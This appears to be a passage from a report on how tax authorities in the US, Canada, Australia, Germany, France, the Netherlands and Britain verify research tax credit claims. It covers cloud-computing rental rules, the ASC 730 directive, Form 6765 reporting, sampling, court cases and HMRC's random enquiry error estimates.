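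The statute covers payments to another person for the right to use computers in qualified research, and it lets the Treasury set the details. Regulation 1.41-2(b)(4), issued in 1989, rules out any computer that the company owns, operates, houses or is the "primary user" of. The Treasury was thinking of time-sharing, in which many customers used terminals connected to one central machine. It has not revised the rule since.

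The primary user condition was a sensible way to catch disguised ownership in 1989, because a company that used a supposedly rented mainframe most of the time might have bought it and moved it to someone else's building. The condition is difficult to apply to cloud computing because neither the statute nor the regulation defines "computer" or "primary user". The computer could be a single chip, a rack of servers, a virtual machine or an entire data centre. A customer that rents capacity on demand also may not know which machines ran its work or who else used them.

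Reserved capacity is a harder problem because the credit depends on what counts as the computer. Suppose an AI company reserves 10,000 of a data centre's 100,000 chips for a year, pays $2 per chip per hour, and uses them only for qualified research. The bill is about $175 million. If the computer is the group of reserved chips, the company is its only user and can't count any of the bill. If it is the whole data centre, the company uses a tenth of it and can count the full bill, which adds about $24.5 million to that year's credit at the 14 percent rate.

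OpenAI asked the Treasury to modernize the rule in June 2026. Andrew Leahey, a tax law professor at Drexel University, supported the request in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026). He argued that companies often need reserved machines for security and performance, and that exclusive use doesn't make a customer the owner. KPMG contributors to The Tax Adviser also want the rule updated. They note that the Treasury looked at the substance of cloud transactions when it issued separate regulations on them in 2025.

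Leahey suggests asking who owns the equipment in substance. The Treasury would presume that a company was buying a service if the provider owned, operated and maintained the machines, kept them off the customer's premises, and bore the usual risks of ownership. Offering similar capacity to unrelated customers would also support the presumption. The IRS could overturn it with evidence that the customer really controlled the equipment or would bear the loss if it fell in value. This is Leahey's proposal, and OpenAI may want something different.

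The new test would still have to stop a company from renting its own computers back to itself. A company could buy servers, transfer them to a provider that did little except send invoices, and claim the rent as a research expense. Examiners applying Leahey's test would catch this if they could see the full contracts. A long lease would be harder to judge. If a customer promises to pay for nearly the whole useful life of a set of chips, the provider may legally own them while the customer bears most of the risk that they become obsolete.

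The Treasury also has reasons to be cautious about loosening the rental rule. A company can't claim the credit for the cost of buying its own servers, so a looser rule would favour renting over buying, even for companies that can easily afford to buy. Congress had small businesses in mind in 1986, and a large AI developer might have rented the same machines without the credit.

Even with a good ownership test, an examiner would still need records of how the computing time was divided between different uses. A company can use the same reserved chips to test a new training method in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, and only the first use could qualify.

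## 2017 to 2026: forms, accounting figures and samples in place of full audits

An examiner who reads payment clauses, traces feed recipes and interviews engineers can review only a few claims. The IRS has therefore looked for evidence that takes less work to check. Since 2017, it has accepted figures from some companies' audited accounts, and it now asks claimants for more detail before an examination starts.

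### The disputes behind the new rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff interviewed IRS officials and tax advisers about the research credit and analysed the largest claimants' returns for *Tax Policy* (2009). About 17,100 corporations claimed the credit in 2005, but 549 of them, each with receipts of at least $1 billion, claimed more than half of the $6 billion total. The IRS could therefore protect much of the money by checking a few hundred companies.

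Those checks often ended in disagreement. For roughly 105 large claimants, GAO compared the credits claimed for 2000 to 2004 with the amounts the IRS was prepared to accept by December 2007. The IRS had cut the total by about $3.0 billion, or 19 percent, with cuts ranging from 9 to 27 percent in individual years. Companies could still contest these cuts, so they don't show how much was wrongly claimed.

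Advisers and IRS officials gave GAO conflicting descriptions of companies' records. Advisers said that most of their clients tracked costs by department, and that examiners rejected studies linking those costs to projects but did not say what they would accept. IRS officials said that more companies had project accounts than the advisers admitted, and that consultants ignored these accounts because using them limited what a company could claim. One consulting firm had moved all its clients to project accounting but found it very difficult.

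GAO thought that some companies doing real research would give up on the credit if the IRS required time records for each project. It also thought that if the IRS accepted estimates from a company's own experts, those experts would have a reason to overstate the research and the IRS would have no way to verify the estimates. GAO recommended that officials and companies jointly develop standards based on ordinary accounting, while ruling out high-level surveys and claims filed long after the research.

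### Starting from the audited accounts

Eight years later, the IRS adopted a method based on the research and development expense that a company reports to investors under ASC 730, the US accounting standard for research costs. The IRS's *Guidance for allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2017), known as the ASC 730 directive, lets a company adjust this figure by a set formula and use the result as its qualified research expenses.

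Companies can use the directive if they have at least $10 million in assets and follow US accounting rules. An independent accountant must have audited their accounts, which must show the research expense on its own line or in a note. The method applies only to original returns filed on time. The table applies the formula to an invented company.

| Step | $ million |
|---|---|
| Research and development expense in the audited accounts | 500.0 |
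| Subtract the expense of foreign entities | −100.0 |
| Subtract excluded costs and all research under contract | −120.0 |
| Subtract the remaining wages and share awards, as the accounts record them | −260.0 |
| Add 95% of the $180 million in taxable wages of research staff | +171.0 |
| Add 95% of the $40 million in taxable wages of their immediate supervisors | +38.0 |
| Add the wages of more senior managers, up to a limit | +20.9 |
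| Amount the IRS accepts | 249.9 |

The excluded costs include quality-control testing, advertising, depreciation, rent, travel, training, overhead, patent costs and severance pay. The company also removes the cost of research that its US employees did abroad. It removes everything it spent on research for customers, even where it bore the risk and kept the rights, and everything it paid outsiders to do research for it. Examiners therefore avoid arguments over contract terms like those in *Smith*. The company can still claim some of these costs separately, but the IRS may examine them.

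The formula then replaces the wage costs in the accounts with the taxable pay that the company reports for each employee. The limit for senior managers is 10 percent of the amounts added for staff and immediate supervisors, which in the example is $20.9 million (10 percent of $209 million). If the senior managers earned $30 million and the company claimed the additional $9.1 million, it would lose protection for the first $20.9 million as well, and examiners could question the full $30 million.

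Someone authorized to sign the company's tax return must certify the calculation under penalty of perjury. The company must also keep its ledgers, organization chart, contracts and a list of the employees whose wages it counted. In return, IRS examiners agree not to challenge the adjusted amount.

This saves a great deal of work because an examiner can check the calculation against the ledger and payroll without asking what any engineer was trying to find out, and nobody has to estimate hours. The formula also deals with the problem of executive pay in *Shami* by limiting senior managers to at most about 9 percent of the wages.

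A company also has less reason to inflate the research line in its accounts than a consultant on a contingent fee has to inflate a credit study. The company prepares its accounts for investors, and moving a cost from one expense line to another doesn't change its profit. The accounts' advantage as evidence could shrink once the research line also determines a tax credit, because the company could then gain by assigning a team to a research department even when it's doubtful that the team does research.

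The directive saves work by skipping the hardest question in an audit. In its *FAQs* on the directive, the IRS explains that it does not determine whether research under the accounting standard is qualified research under the tax code, and only accepts the adjusted figure as sufficient evidence of the expenses. Nobody has to apply the four-part test to each business component or check that 80 percent of the work was experimental. If a company charges a programmer's whole salary to research, 95 percent of it could count toward the credit even if she spends half the year on routine maintenance.

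The accountant's audit doesn't close this gap, because auditors give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, and an error in the research line affects that opinion only if it is large enough to matter to investors. The directive also covers only expenses from the year for which the company claims the credit, so the company may still have to prove its spending in the earlier years used in the formula.

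The IRS tightened the directive's terms for tax periods ending on or after 31 July 2020. Under *Guidance for Allowance of the Credit for Increasing Research Activities* (2020), a company must use documents to satisfy the examination team that its figures are correct. It must also explain how it looked for costs that did not belong in the research line, and show that it has internal controls against material errors in its accounts. If it fails to support its figures, an IRS manager can decide that the directive doesn't apply. The IRS labels this version historical on its website, but its December 2025 instructions still include how to report under the directive.

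An AI developer could not use this method directly for a safety spending claim, because US accounting rules require a figure for research and development but do not define safety work or require a separate figure for it.

### What a refund claim must contain

The directive does not cover refund claims, which had worried the IRS for years. Officials told GAO that companies often revised their claims late in an audit, after examiners had spent a lot of time on the earlier version. The officials also said that in many cases the company settled for half the money as soon as the IRS objected.

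A 2021 IRS legal memorandum set out what a research credit refund claim must contain. According to the IRS (2025), a company filing a claim postmarked after 18 June 2024 must identify all the business components in the claim and the research activities for each one, and give its total expenses for wages, supplies and contract research. Until 10 January 2027, companies have 45 days to correct an incomplete claim. The IRS had previously planned to stop allowing this a year earlier.

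These rules make a company commit to a set of projects before an examiner starts work, and they let the IRS reject a claim that gives only a total. They help little when a consultant can write a plausible list of projects for a weak claim. In *George*, the judge needed feed recipes and flock dates to find out which of the listed trials the company could support.

The IRS removed its references to the memorandum from the form's instructions in February 2026. KPMG's *Final updated instructions for Form 6765* (2026) still advises companies to keep following the memorandum for refund claims, because the section of the form that asks for similar details is not yet required for the years concerned.

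### Expenses by component

That section, Section G of Form 6765, applies the same approach to original returns. Under the IRS instructions, a company must list its business components from largest to smallest by qualified research expenses. It stops when the list covers 80 percent of the total or reaches 50 components, and it combines the rest on one line. If a company has 300 components and the 50 largest account for 65 percent of its expenses, it lists those 50 and combines the rest.

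For each component on the list, the company gives a name or code that matches its own records and states whether the component is a product, a process or something else. It divides wages among the people who did the research, their immediate supervisors and support staff, and lists the costs of supplies, computer rental and contract research separately. Elsewhere on the form, the company reports how many components it had, how much of the claim was for officers' wages, and whether it has started counting any new category of expense.

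An examiner can use these answers to choose where to look. For example, an examiner who sees a large claim for officers' pay might ask the questions the courts asked in *Shami* and *Moore*, and one who sees a new category of expense might check that the company also counted it in earlier years.

Section G is optional for tax years beginning before 2026 and compulsory after that, with two exceptions for small claimants. Start-ups that qualify to use the credit against payroll taxes, and choose to, don't have to complete it. Nor do companies with at most $1.5 million of qualified research expenses and at most $50 million of average annual receipts, if they claim the credit on an original return.

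A company that uses the ASC 730 directive can enter its adjusted accounting figure as a single item. If that item makes up at least 80 percent of its qualified research expenses, the company doesn't have to list any components. A very large company may therefore tell the IRS less about its projects than a medium-sized one does.

Companies have complained about the work involved. In Bloomberg Government's *IRS R&D Credit Form Needs Better Fit With Taxpayer Expectations* (2026), two advisers from the accounting firm Baker Tilly argue that many businesses don't record wages in the three categories. They suspect the IRS wanted the split because of the Tax Court's ruling on supervision and support in *Little Sandy Coal*, which the Seventh Circuit later rejected. They also report that in a discussion of the form among more than 100 research credit advisers, participants interpreted several of its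 questions differently.

A group of manufacturers' associations took a broader complaint to the Treasury on 30 March 2026. They said the reporting went far beyond the documents companies normally produce, and that engineers were spending more and more time explaining their work to tax departments. They also objected that examination teams interpreted the rules differently and sometimes assumed wrongdoing. They asked the Treasury to work with companies on a simpler form.

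The objection to the wage categories is strong. Even David Hudson, a senior IRS adviser, had wondered on 17 March whether companies would "cobble the information together" in a way that did the agency little good. The objection to listing components is weaker, because regardless of what the form requires, the law already requires a company to show that each component qualifies and to connect its expenses to it.

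### Checking a sample of projects

Companies with thousands of projects have a more specific objection to Section G, because they often study a random sample in detail and apply the result to the rest. The IRS permits this if the method follows its published procedure.

Suppose a company has 2,000 projects that cost $50,000 each, or $100 million in total. It picks 100 at random, studies the evidence for each, and finds that 70 qualify in full. Its best estimate is that 70 percent of the spending, or $70 million, qualifies. Another random 100 would probably have given a slightly different answer, so the estimate has a margin of error:

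margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) × √(1 − 100 ÷ 2,000) ≈ 0.088

The first square root measures how much the result would vary from sample to sample. The second slightly reduces that figure because the sample covers 5 percent of the projects. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, so the true amount is probably between $61 million and $79 million. If the company studied 400 projects and 70 percent again qualified, the range would narrow to between $66 million and $74 million. An IRS examiner could test the claim by repeating the work on the sampled projects instead of all 2,000.

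The samples in the court cases were much less precise. In *Suder*, 11 of the 12 projects tried qualified. If those 12 had been a random sample of the 76, the result would have been consistent with a true qualifying share as low as about 65 percent. The judge could apply the result to all 76 projects because both sides had agreed to that.

A large random sample can't correct poor evidence about the projects in it. If the company relies on a manager's generous guess for each sampled project, it extends the same exaggeration to the other 1,900. Companies often use interviews and employee surveys in this work. Roberson and colleagues report that the IRS frequently challenges companies' sampling methods in examinations.

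Section G removes much of what a company saves by sampling, because the company must list its largest components whether or not they were in the sample. A random sample of 100 projects out of 2,000 would on average include only two or three of the 50 largest, so the company would have to study the other 47 or so to fill in the form. It must also rank its components by qualified expenses, which it can't do reliably for projects it hasn't studied.

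The form lets a company combine its smaller components on one line, so Roberson and colleagues go too far when they write that it requires a company to report all of them. A company can also reduce the problem by studying all its most expensive projects and sampling only the rest. The resulting list may still be wrong, because an expensive project can contain little qualified research, while a cheaper one outside the sample may contain a lot.

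Hudson accepted the main criticism at the same event on 17 March. "You shouldn't have to go outside your sample," he said, and he told companies to expect changes to the form. Roberson and colleagues were still waiting for those changes in June 2026. Without the changes, companies would have to follow the existing instructions when they file their 2026 returns in 2027.

### Fewer people to do the checking

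The IRS designed these methods to make better use of its examiners, but it now has far fewer examiners. In 2025 it lost about 27 percent of its workforce, including about 26 percent of the revenue agents who conduct audits. Congress has also cut the extra funding it gave the agency in 2022 from nearly $80 billion to $37.6 billion.

The research credit is especially exposed because the IRS has lost engineers and the MITRE contracts for reviewing internal software. The accounting directive reduces the need for technical judgement, but reviewing a sample of software projects still requires someone who can tell an experiment from ordinary programming. Roberson and colleagues expect companies to spend more time teaching IRS engineers about their industries. If so, examiners will depend more on explanations from the companies they are checking.

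The agency has responded partly by trying to settle questions before companies file their returns. In 2025 it simplified applications for *pre-filing agreements*, in which a company and the IRS agree in advance on how to treat an issue, and it named the research credit as a suitable subject. Some large companies can instead join the *compliance assurance process*, a voluntary audit that takes place while they prepare the claim. They can discuss their records and sampling plans with the IRS early enough to change them. These programmes can shorten later audits, but they need IRS staff, and Roberson and colleagues warn that shortages may delay complex cases.

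The IRS also relies more on software to choose which returns to examine. Roberson and colleagues expect it to look for sudden jumps in the credit and for companies whose research expenses are unusually high compared with their total wages or revenue. They think agents are also using AI to draft document requests and analyse data. Companies use AI to write up their research, and examiners have started looking for stock phrases that recur across projects and for descriptions that don't match the original records.

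This kind of software is better at finding unusual claims than wrong ones. If a company relabels the same share of its ordinary engineering as research every year, its credit won't jump, and if its competitors do the same, its ratios will look normal too.

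## Other countries: technical experts and approval in advance

In the United States, the IRS judges both the research and its cost, usually after the company has filed its claim. Canada, Australia, Germany, France and the Netherlands have specialists judge the research, and all five offer some way to find out whether a project counts as research before the state pays. An official decision at that stage that it does is called *advance certification*.

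| Country | Who judges the research | When | Must the tax office accept the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | A technical adviser at the tax agency | After the claim, or before the work for smaller firms | The tax agency makes the decision itself |
| Australia | A government board | Before or after the company registers the work | Yes, if the board makes a formal finding |
| Germany | A separate certification office | Before, during or after the work | Yes |
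| France | The tax office, sometimes advised by a research ministry expert | Usually after the claim, or before the work on request | Not the expert's advice, but an advance ruling binds it |
| Netherlands | A government enterprise agency | Before the work | Yes |

### Canada: one reviewer for the work, another for the costs

Canada gives tax credits for "scientific research and experimental development" (SR&ED). The Canada Revenue Agency chooses claims for review based on risk or at random. According to its guide for claimants, *The SR&ED Review Process* (2025), it generally assigns two people to each review. A research and technology adviser decides whether the work qualifies and writes a report on it. A financial reviewer then uses that report to adjust the costs.

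The reviewers interview the people who did or supervised the work. They also look at records and materials from the work, such as test notes, photographs, scrap and logs of software changes. The agency prefers documents that are dated and specific to the work, and it warns that oral statements do not replace them. If a company won't supply something, the reviewers can ask its clients or contractors for it. The agency aims to finish within 180 days for 90 percent of claims that could produce a cash refund.

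If a dispute goes to court, the judge applies five questions that Judge Bowman of the Tax Court of Canada set out in *Northwest Hydraulic Consultants* (1998):

1. Was there a technological uncertainty that routine engineering could not remove?
2. Did the company form hypotheses aimed at that uncertainty?
3. Did it test and revise them by scientific method?
4. Did the work lead to a technological advance?
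5. Did the company keep detailed records of its hypotheses, tests and results as it went along?

A failed project can pass the fourth question, because Bowman regarded ruling out a hypothesis as an advance. Canadian judges have some discretion on the fifth, although it sounds stricter than the US rule on records. In *RIS-Christie* (1998), the Federal Court of Appeal said that a judge could find that a company had done systematic research if it had a plausible explanation for missing documents, or if its research had clearly produced an advance.

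The first question differs most from current US law, under which only the information available to the company matters. A Canadian company has to show that competent professionals in its field could not have resolved the technical uncertainty by ordinary means. The Canadian standard is close to the "discovery test" that the US Treasury dropped.

The difference mattered in the Tax Court of Canada's *Vortex Energy Services Ltd. v. His Majesty the King* (2025). Vortex wanted to mount a high-efficiency water heater on a truck or trailer for crews fracking oil and gas wells in Alberta. It claimed research spending of C$1,454,874 for 2014 and C$507,989 for 2015. The first heater shook apart during a test because a bigger flame caused vibrations that broke the welds. Two later units worked, and one of the owners testified that nobody else had built a mobile version.

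Judge Spiro allowed none of Vortex's claim. The company had argued that it did not know how to design the heater, but it called no independent engineer to say whether others in the field would have known. Without that evidence, Spiro had to accept the government's assumption that there was no technological uncertainty. Vortex's only hypothesis was that new engineering guidelines and control software could produce a working mobile heater, and Spiro rejected it because it just restated the aim of the project. He warned other judges not to become so intrigued by complex work that they assume routine engineering could not have done it.

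The tax agency's reviewer testified too, but Spiro did not let the reviewer say whether the work qualified, because that is a question of law for the judge. A technical adviser's opinion can therefore decide a claim inside the agency but carry no weight at trial. The agency's written guidance doesn't bind judges either. In *National R&D Inc. v. Canada* (2022), a company argued that the five questions conflicted with the agency's revised guidance, but the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the questions, according to the digest in the Federal Courts Reports.

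Canafric, a maker of frozen pies, won its case in 2023 by satisfying all five questions. The result depends on evidence about the field and the tests, not on how impressive the product is, so a pie recipe can qualify as research when the only heater of its kind does not.

### Canada's approval of plans

Since 1 April 2026, businesses with gross income below C$25 million have been able to ask the Canada Revenue Agency for the technical decision before they start work. The agency's *Innovate with confidence* (2026) describes this process, called pre-claim approval. A business can submit up to three projects. The agency promises a decision within eight weeks, and an approval can last up to three years.

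A technical adviser studies the plan and may meet the company for two to five hours. The meeting is mandatory for first-time claimants. The Canada Revenue Agency's *After you apply* says the company should be ready to discuss the state of knowledge, the uncertainty it wants to resolve, its first hypothesis and its planned experiments. Vortex failed in court on these points, years after building its heaters. An adviser who raised them at the start could have prompted it to consult an engineer or write a testable hypothesis.

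Knowing early that its project qualifies also helps a small company plan more safely, because the credit can be large. The law firm Miller Thomson reports that the limit on spending eligible for the 35 percent refundable credit has risen from C$3 million to C$6 million a year, so a company with little or no tax to pay could receive up to C$2.1 million in cash.

But the adviser can judge only the plan. Before the work starts, nobody can say whether the company will test its hypotheses properly, achieve an advance or keep records, which the last three *Northwest Hydraulic* questions cover. Good research also tends to depart from its plan, because early results change what is worth trying next. The agency "encourages" a company to contact it about material changes, which is weak protection when an approval can last three years. Miller Thomson says the agency can still review an approved project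 if the actual work differs significantly from the description, or if the spending doesn't seem to match that description.

The costs also remain open to review. If every project in a claim has approval, the Canada Revenue Agency aims to complete any such review in 90 days instead of 180, according to its *Infographic* (2026). A company can't appeal a refusal, but it can change its plan and apply again, or do the work and file an ordinary claim.

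Canada has tried to give earlier answers several times before. The agency invited companies to join a pilot that might remove the need for on-site reviews after filing (Village Gamer, 2013). It also ran an advisory service that gave no certainty, and cancelled it in 2016 (RSM Canada, *What you need to know about the SRED programs increased focus*). One of the replacements, the Pre-Claim Review, covered both the work and the spending. The agency promised to accept the entire claim when the company filed it, according to a notice published by CISC-ICCA, the Canadian steel construction institute. The 2026 process can give an answer earlier than that review did, but the answer covers less because there is no spending to check yet.

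### Australia: findings that bind the tax office

In Australia, a company must register its research activities for each year before it can claim a tax offset for them. A government board handles registration, and the tax office checks the spending. The main court case, the Federal Court of Australia's *Moreton Resources Limited v Innovation and Science Australia* (2019), explains how these two roles relate. Innovation and Science Australia was the board's name at the time.

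Registration alone does not mean the board agrees with the company. The board can examine the registered activities and make a formal finding on whether they qualify, and that finding binds the head of the tax office. It can also find against a company for lack of information. The company can ask for an internal review, then go to a tribunal, then appeal to the Federal Court on questions of law.

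The law covers two kinds of research activity. *Core* activities are experiments whose outcome nobody could know in advance from current knowledge, information or experience. The company must proceed from a hypothesis through experiment and observation to a logical conclusion, and must do the work to generate new knowledge. *Supporting* activities are other work directly related to core activities. If a company tests a new alloy, the test can be a core activity and building the test rig a supporting one.

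Several kinds of work can never be core, including market research, management studies, mineral exploration, patent administration and activities associated with legal compliance. They can count as supporting activities only if the company does them for the *dominant purpose* of supporting core research. The same test applies to work that produces goods or services, or is directly related to producing them.

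### The dominant purpose test

An activity can have several purposes, and the test depends on which one is dominant. Suppose a brewery wants to know how a new yeast behaves in a full-size tank. It brews a batch, takes samples and sells the beer. If it would have brewed that day anyway to fill its orders, the dominant purpose was probably to make beer. If it stopped normal production for an extra batch and sold the beer only to recover some of the cost, the dominant purpose was probably to support the experiment, even if the ingredients, staff and beer were the same as in the first case.

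An examiner therefore needs evidence of why the brewery made the batch. Useful records would include the production schedule, unfilled orders, and any message showing who asked for the batch. It also helps to know what the brewery would have done without the experiment, as the US court asked about raw materials in *Union Carbide*. In Australia, the answer would be evidence of purpose but not the whole test.

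The result depends heavily on where one activity ends and the next begins. Suppose a factory runs a production line for ten days at A$100,000 a day. It spends seven days on customers' orders and three making test pieces. If the whole run is one activity, it was mainly for customers, so none of the A$1 million counts. If the testing is a separate activity, its three days could count, which is A$300,000. If the factory had instead spent seven days on testing and three on orders, the company would want to treat the run as one activity, because all ten days might then count, including the three of ordinary production. The board doesn't have to accept the company's divisions, because it can make a finding on all or part of a registered activity.

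The wording can be awkward when applied to software. According to papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) released under freedom of information law, software developed for the dominant purpose of internal administration counts only if it also has the dominant purpose of supporting core research. Little software could meet both descriptions. A program for scheduling a laboratory's experiments might, if its use counts as administration but the company built it only because the experiments required it.

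The test is more flexible than a list of job titles or cost types. Its weakness is that a company can describe its own reasons differently once money depends on them. An AI developer could describe work on filtering a chatbot's harmful answers as either safety research or preparing a product for sale, and both descriptions could be partly true.

### A gas plant that ran for five days

Moreton Resources wanted to turn coal into gas underground at a site near Kingaroy, Queensland, and burn the gas to generate electricity. The company would set fire to a coal seam, pump in air and draw the gas up through wells. It built a pilot plant and lit the coal on 15 March 2010. Five days later, a well casing broke and the company shut the plant down. Tests later found benzene and toluene in nearby groundwater, and the state ordered Moreton not to restart.

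Moreton claimed the tax offset for the three years to June 2014, mostly for cleaning up the site. It first argued that the cleanup was core research. The tribunal disagreed because much of the work was associated with complying with statutory requirements, and Moreton did not challenge that conclusion in the Federal Court. There it relied on its other argument, that the work supported the original pilot. It could argue this because the offset also covers work that supports core research from an earlier year.

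The argument could work only if the pilot itself was core research, and the tribunal had decided that it was not. The tribunal thought Moreton had tested existing technology at a particular site "and nothing more". On appeal, the board defended this reasoning by arguing that using known methods to measure something unknown is observation, not experiment. But nothing in the definition of core activities rules out applying old technology in a new place. The board's distinction makes some sense, since drilling a hole to see whether there is coal underneath is not necessarily an experiment, but the law already excludes exploring for minerals.

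The Full Federal Court, a bench of three judges, held in July 2019 that the tribunal had misread the definition. EY (2019) took the judgment to support the view that a trial to discover something unknown can be core research. The judges sent the case back to the tribunal to decide whether the clean-up had the dominant purpose of supporting the pilot, because that required a close look at the facts.

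The facts in the judgment made that question hard to answer. Moreton's 2008 plan for the pilot listed groundwater monitoring among its trials, because one aim was to show that the process could run safely. After the accident, the state also required groundwater monitoring. A worker could therefore take the same sample to learn how the process behaved, to obey the state's order, or, often, for both reasons.

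Moreton's case looks strongest for the first of the three years. In December 2011, a manager was still writing down the steps for relighting the coal, so studying the contamination could help the company resume its experiment. The case looks much weaker after June 2013, when a new board abandoned the project. Refilling a dam, removing fences and reseeding the land in 2014 had little to do with learning about gas, and Moreton was legally obliged to restore the site whether or not it ever ran another test. It had also dosed the groundwater with magnesium sulphate to encourage bacteria to break down the benzene. That may have been an experiment in its own right, but its purpose was to clean water rather than to support the gas pilot.

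Moreton had also described the project differently to different officials. A scientific panel advising the state reported that the company said it was running a "small-scale facility of well-tested technology", not a trial of something new. That description might reassure an environmental regulator, but it weakened a claim for research money. Moreton later said that the panel had misstated its position on its technical staff, without explaining how. A company may slant what it tells a regulator as well as what it tells a tax office, so neither description proves what Moreton thought it was doing.

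The process was slow even with a specialist board. The board refused the claims in August 2015, and the tribunal did not agree with it until September 2018. When the Federal Court sent the case back, more than seven years had passed since the end of the first year in dispute, and Moreton still did not know whether any of the work qualified.

### Germany, France and the Netherlands

Germany most clearly separates deciding whether a project is research from checking its costs. Under its Research Allowance Act, in force since 2020, a company applies to a certification office, whose technical staff decide from a written description whether the project is research. The company then takes the certificate to its tax office, which must accept that decision and checks only the costs, including whether they belong to the certified project. Neither office has to do the other's job, but a tax inspector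 can't correct the certification office if it is too generous.

In France, the tax administration makes the final decision. It can ask the research ministry to have an expert examine a company's technical file, but only tax officials can propose an adjustment. Inspectors can therefore consult specialists in many fields without employing them, but the result can depend on which expert gets the file, since experts can disagree as widely as they did in *Norwest*. A French company can also ask for a binding ruling before it starts a project. If the administration doesn't reply within three months, the request counts as approved. This protects companies from delay, but a project could be approved without anyone having properly examined it.

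The Netherlands requires approval in advance. A company describes its projects and estimates its research hours to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which issues a declaration that lets the company pay less payroll tax. The company must then record the hours its staff work on each project and report the total after the year ends. If the agency approved 4,000 hours and the staff worked 3,100, the company reports 3,100 and loses the relief on the other 900.

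This partly solves the problem with approving plans, because the agency learns how much of the planned work took place. It also avoids the reconstructions that US judges had to assess in *Shami* and *Suder*, since a Dutch company knows from the start that it will need a record of its hours. The log is less useful for showing what people did in those hours. An engineer who fixes a routine fault can enter the time under an approved project, and the agency would have to compare the log with test results or designs to find out.

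## 2020 to 2026: measuring how much claimed research was not research

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began checking claims at random to measure how much money still went to work that wasn't research, and found that the problem was several times larger than it had estimated. A government can't use court cases or ordinary audits to measure this, because officials choose which claims to examine and companies choose which decisions to fight. Nor can it use technical experts and advance approvals, though these can improve decisions on individual projects.

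### The British test

Under the British government's guidelines, a project is research and development if it seeks an advance in science or technology by resolving a scientific or technological uncertainty. The advance must add to the knowledge or capability of the whole field, not just the company's own. A question counts as uncertain if a competent professional in the field could not readily work out the answer from public information. As in the United States, a company can qualify by working out something a rival knows but keeps secret. Otherwise, the British test is closer to Canada's than to current US law.

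Until 2024, Britain ran two main schemes, a more generous one for small and medium-sized companies and another mostly for large ones. Claims grew from 43,665 in 2015–16 to 89,300 in 2020–21, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. HMRC had about 100 people checking claims in 2020–21, or roughly one for every 890. About half of claimants sent no explanation of their research with the claim.

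### How the random enquiries work

HMRC started a mandatory random enquiry programme for small and medium-sized companies to better measure wrong claims. The programme left out large businesses because each already has an HMRC compliance manager who follows its tax affairs closely. The first sample had 500 claims, according to *Assessing HMRC's approach to Research and Development tax reliefs*, by the tax advisers Arnold and Halligan. The blog post *Error and fraud in R&D tax credits* (2026) notes that HMRC had finished checking 97 percent of the sample when it published the results.

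HMRC selects the claims at random within groups based on size, then weights the results to represent all claims. Suppose a scheme pays £900 million on small claims and £2 billion on large ones. Officers check 100 of each, and find that 40 percent of the money in the small claims and 10 percent in the large ones was wrongly claimed. The estimate for the whole scheme is £360 million plus £200 million, or about 19 percent of the £2.9 billion total. A simple average of the two rates would give 25 percent, which is too high because most of the money is in the large claims.

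The auditor's report in HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) describes the third programme in most detail. HMRC sampled 350 claims filed between November 2023 and February 2024. When it made its estimate, it had closed 334 of the cases, and it used caseworkers' views of the likely result for the other 16. Caseworkers found something wrong in 109 of the closed cases, or 33 percent. That isn't an estimate for all claims, because HMRC deliberately sampled large claims at a higher rate.

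HMRC also raised its estimate to allow for mistakes that the caseworkers missed. For example, if caseworkers find £10 million of wrong claims and probably catch 80 percent of the total, the true figure is about £12.5 million. HMRC rechecked a random set of cases in the first two programmes to measure how much caseworkers missed, and decided from the results that it didn't need to recheck cases in the third.

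The programme reports "error and fraud" as one figure. HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) defines the term to cover everything from honest mistakes and failure to take reasonable care to deliberate false claims. A common error is including spending on work outside a qualifying project. The figure depends on caseworkers' judgment, so if a caseworker wrongly decides that a project isn't research, the estimate counts that project as an error.

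### From 3.6 percent to 16.7 percent

HMRC had estimated that companies wrongly claimed £336 million in 2020–21, or 3.6 percent of the cost of the reliefs. In July 2023, after the first random enquiries, it raised the estimate to £1.13 billion, or 16.7 percent. The rate rose more sharply than the amount because the two estimates imply different total costs, about £9.3 billion and £6.7 billion. *Action on R&D error and fraud vital* (2023), by the Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, reports that about half of the claims had some fault but fewer than 10 percent showed signs of fraud.

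The scheme for small and medium-sized companies accounted for most of the increase. The think tank TaxWatch reported in *Around £1bn per year lost to fraud and error* (2023) that the scheme's estimated rate of fraud and error rose from 5.5 to 24.4 percent.

The earlier estimate was so low because HMRC had no random sample of research claims to base it on, and HMRC has since acknowledged that its understanding was incomplete. A tax office that checks only suspicious claims learns little about the rest. Many of the other claims gave officers little basis for suspicion because they didn't describe the research and were little more than a number on a tax return.

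HMRC made the same mistake for 2021–22. It first estimated the loss at £469 million, or 4.9 percent, according to International Tax Review's *HMRC sends ‘nudge’ letters to 2,000 companies over R&D tax fraud*. From its second random programme, HMRC estimated the loss at £1.3 billion, or 17.6 percent.

### Where the wrong claims were

Caseworkers in the second programme found that 49 percent of claims were fully correct. In another 21 percent, the company had done some research but claimed too much for it. The remaining 30 percent contained no qualifying research.

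HMRC published the results in 11 size bands. The table combines them into three.

| Spending in the claim | Share of all claims | Share of all relief | Part of the relief that was wrong | Share of all wrongly claimed relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £100,000 | 58% | 8% | 46% | 15% |
| £100,000 to £1 million | 36% | 46% | 36% | 64% |
| Over £1 million | 6% | 46% | 12% | 22% |

The smallest claims were wrong most often but made up only 15 percent of the lost money. Nearly two-thirds of the loss was in the middle group, whose claims were large enough to be expensive but came from companies too small to have their own compliance manager at HMRC. If HMRC had concentrated on the claims with the highest error rate, it would have spent most of its time on the smallest ones.

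Error rates differed just as much between some other groups. First-time claimants got 64 percent of the money wrong, compared with about 21 percent for companies that had claimed before. Hotels, restaurants and caterers got 91 percent wrong, although they claimed only about £20 million in total. Manufacturers got 15 percent wrong.

Overall, companies that used a specialist adviser got 28 percent of the money wrong, compared with 21 percent for the others. The gap was widest for claims with £100,000 to £250,000 of spending, at 57 percent compared with 11 percent, but in some smaller bands the companies without specialists did worse. Each of these bands contained a small part of the sample, so comparisons within them are unreliable. Companies with weak claims may also be more likely to hire a specialist, or to be approached by one.

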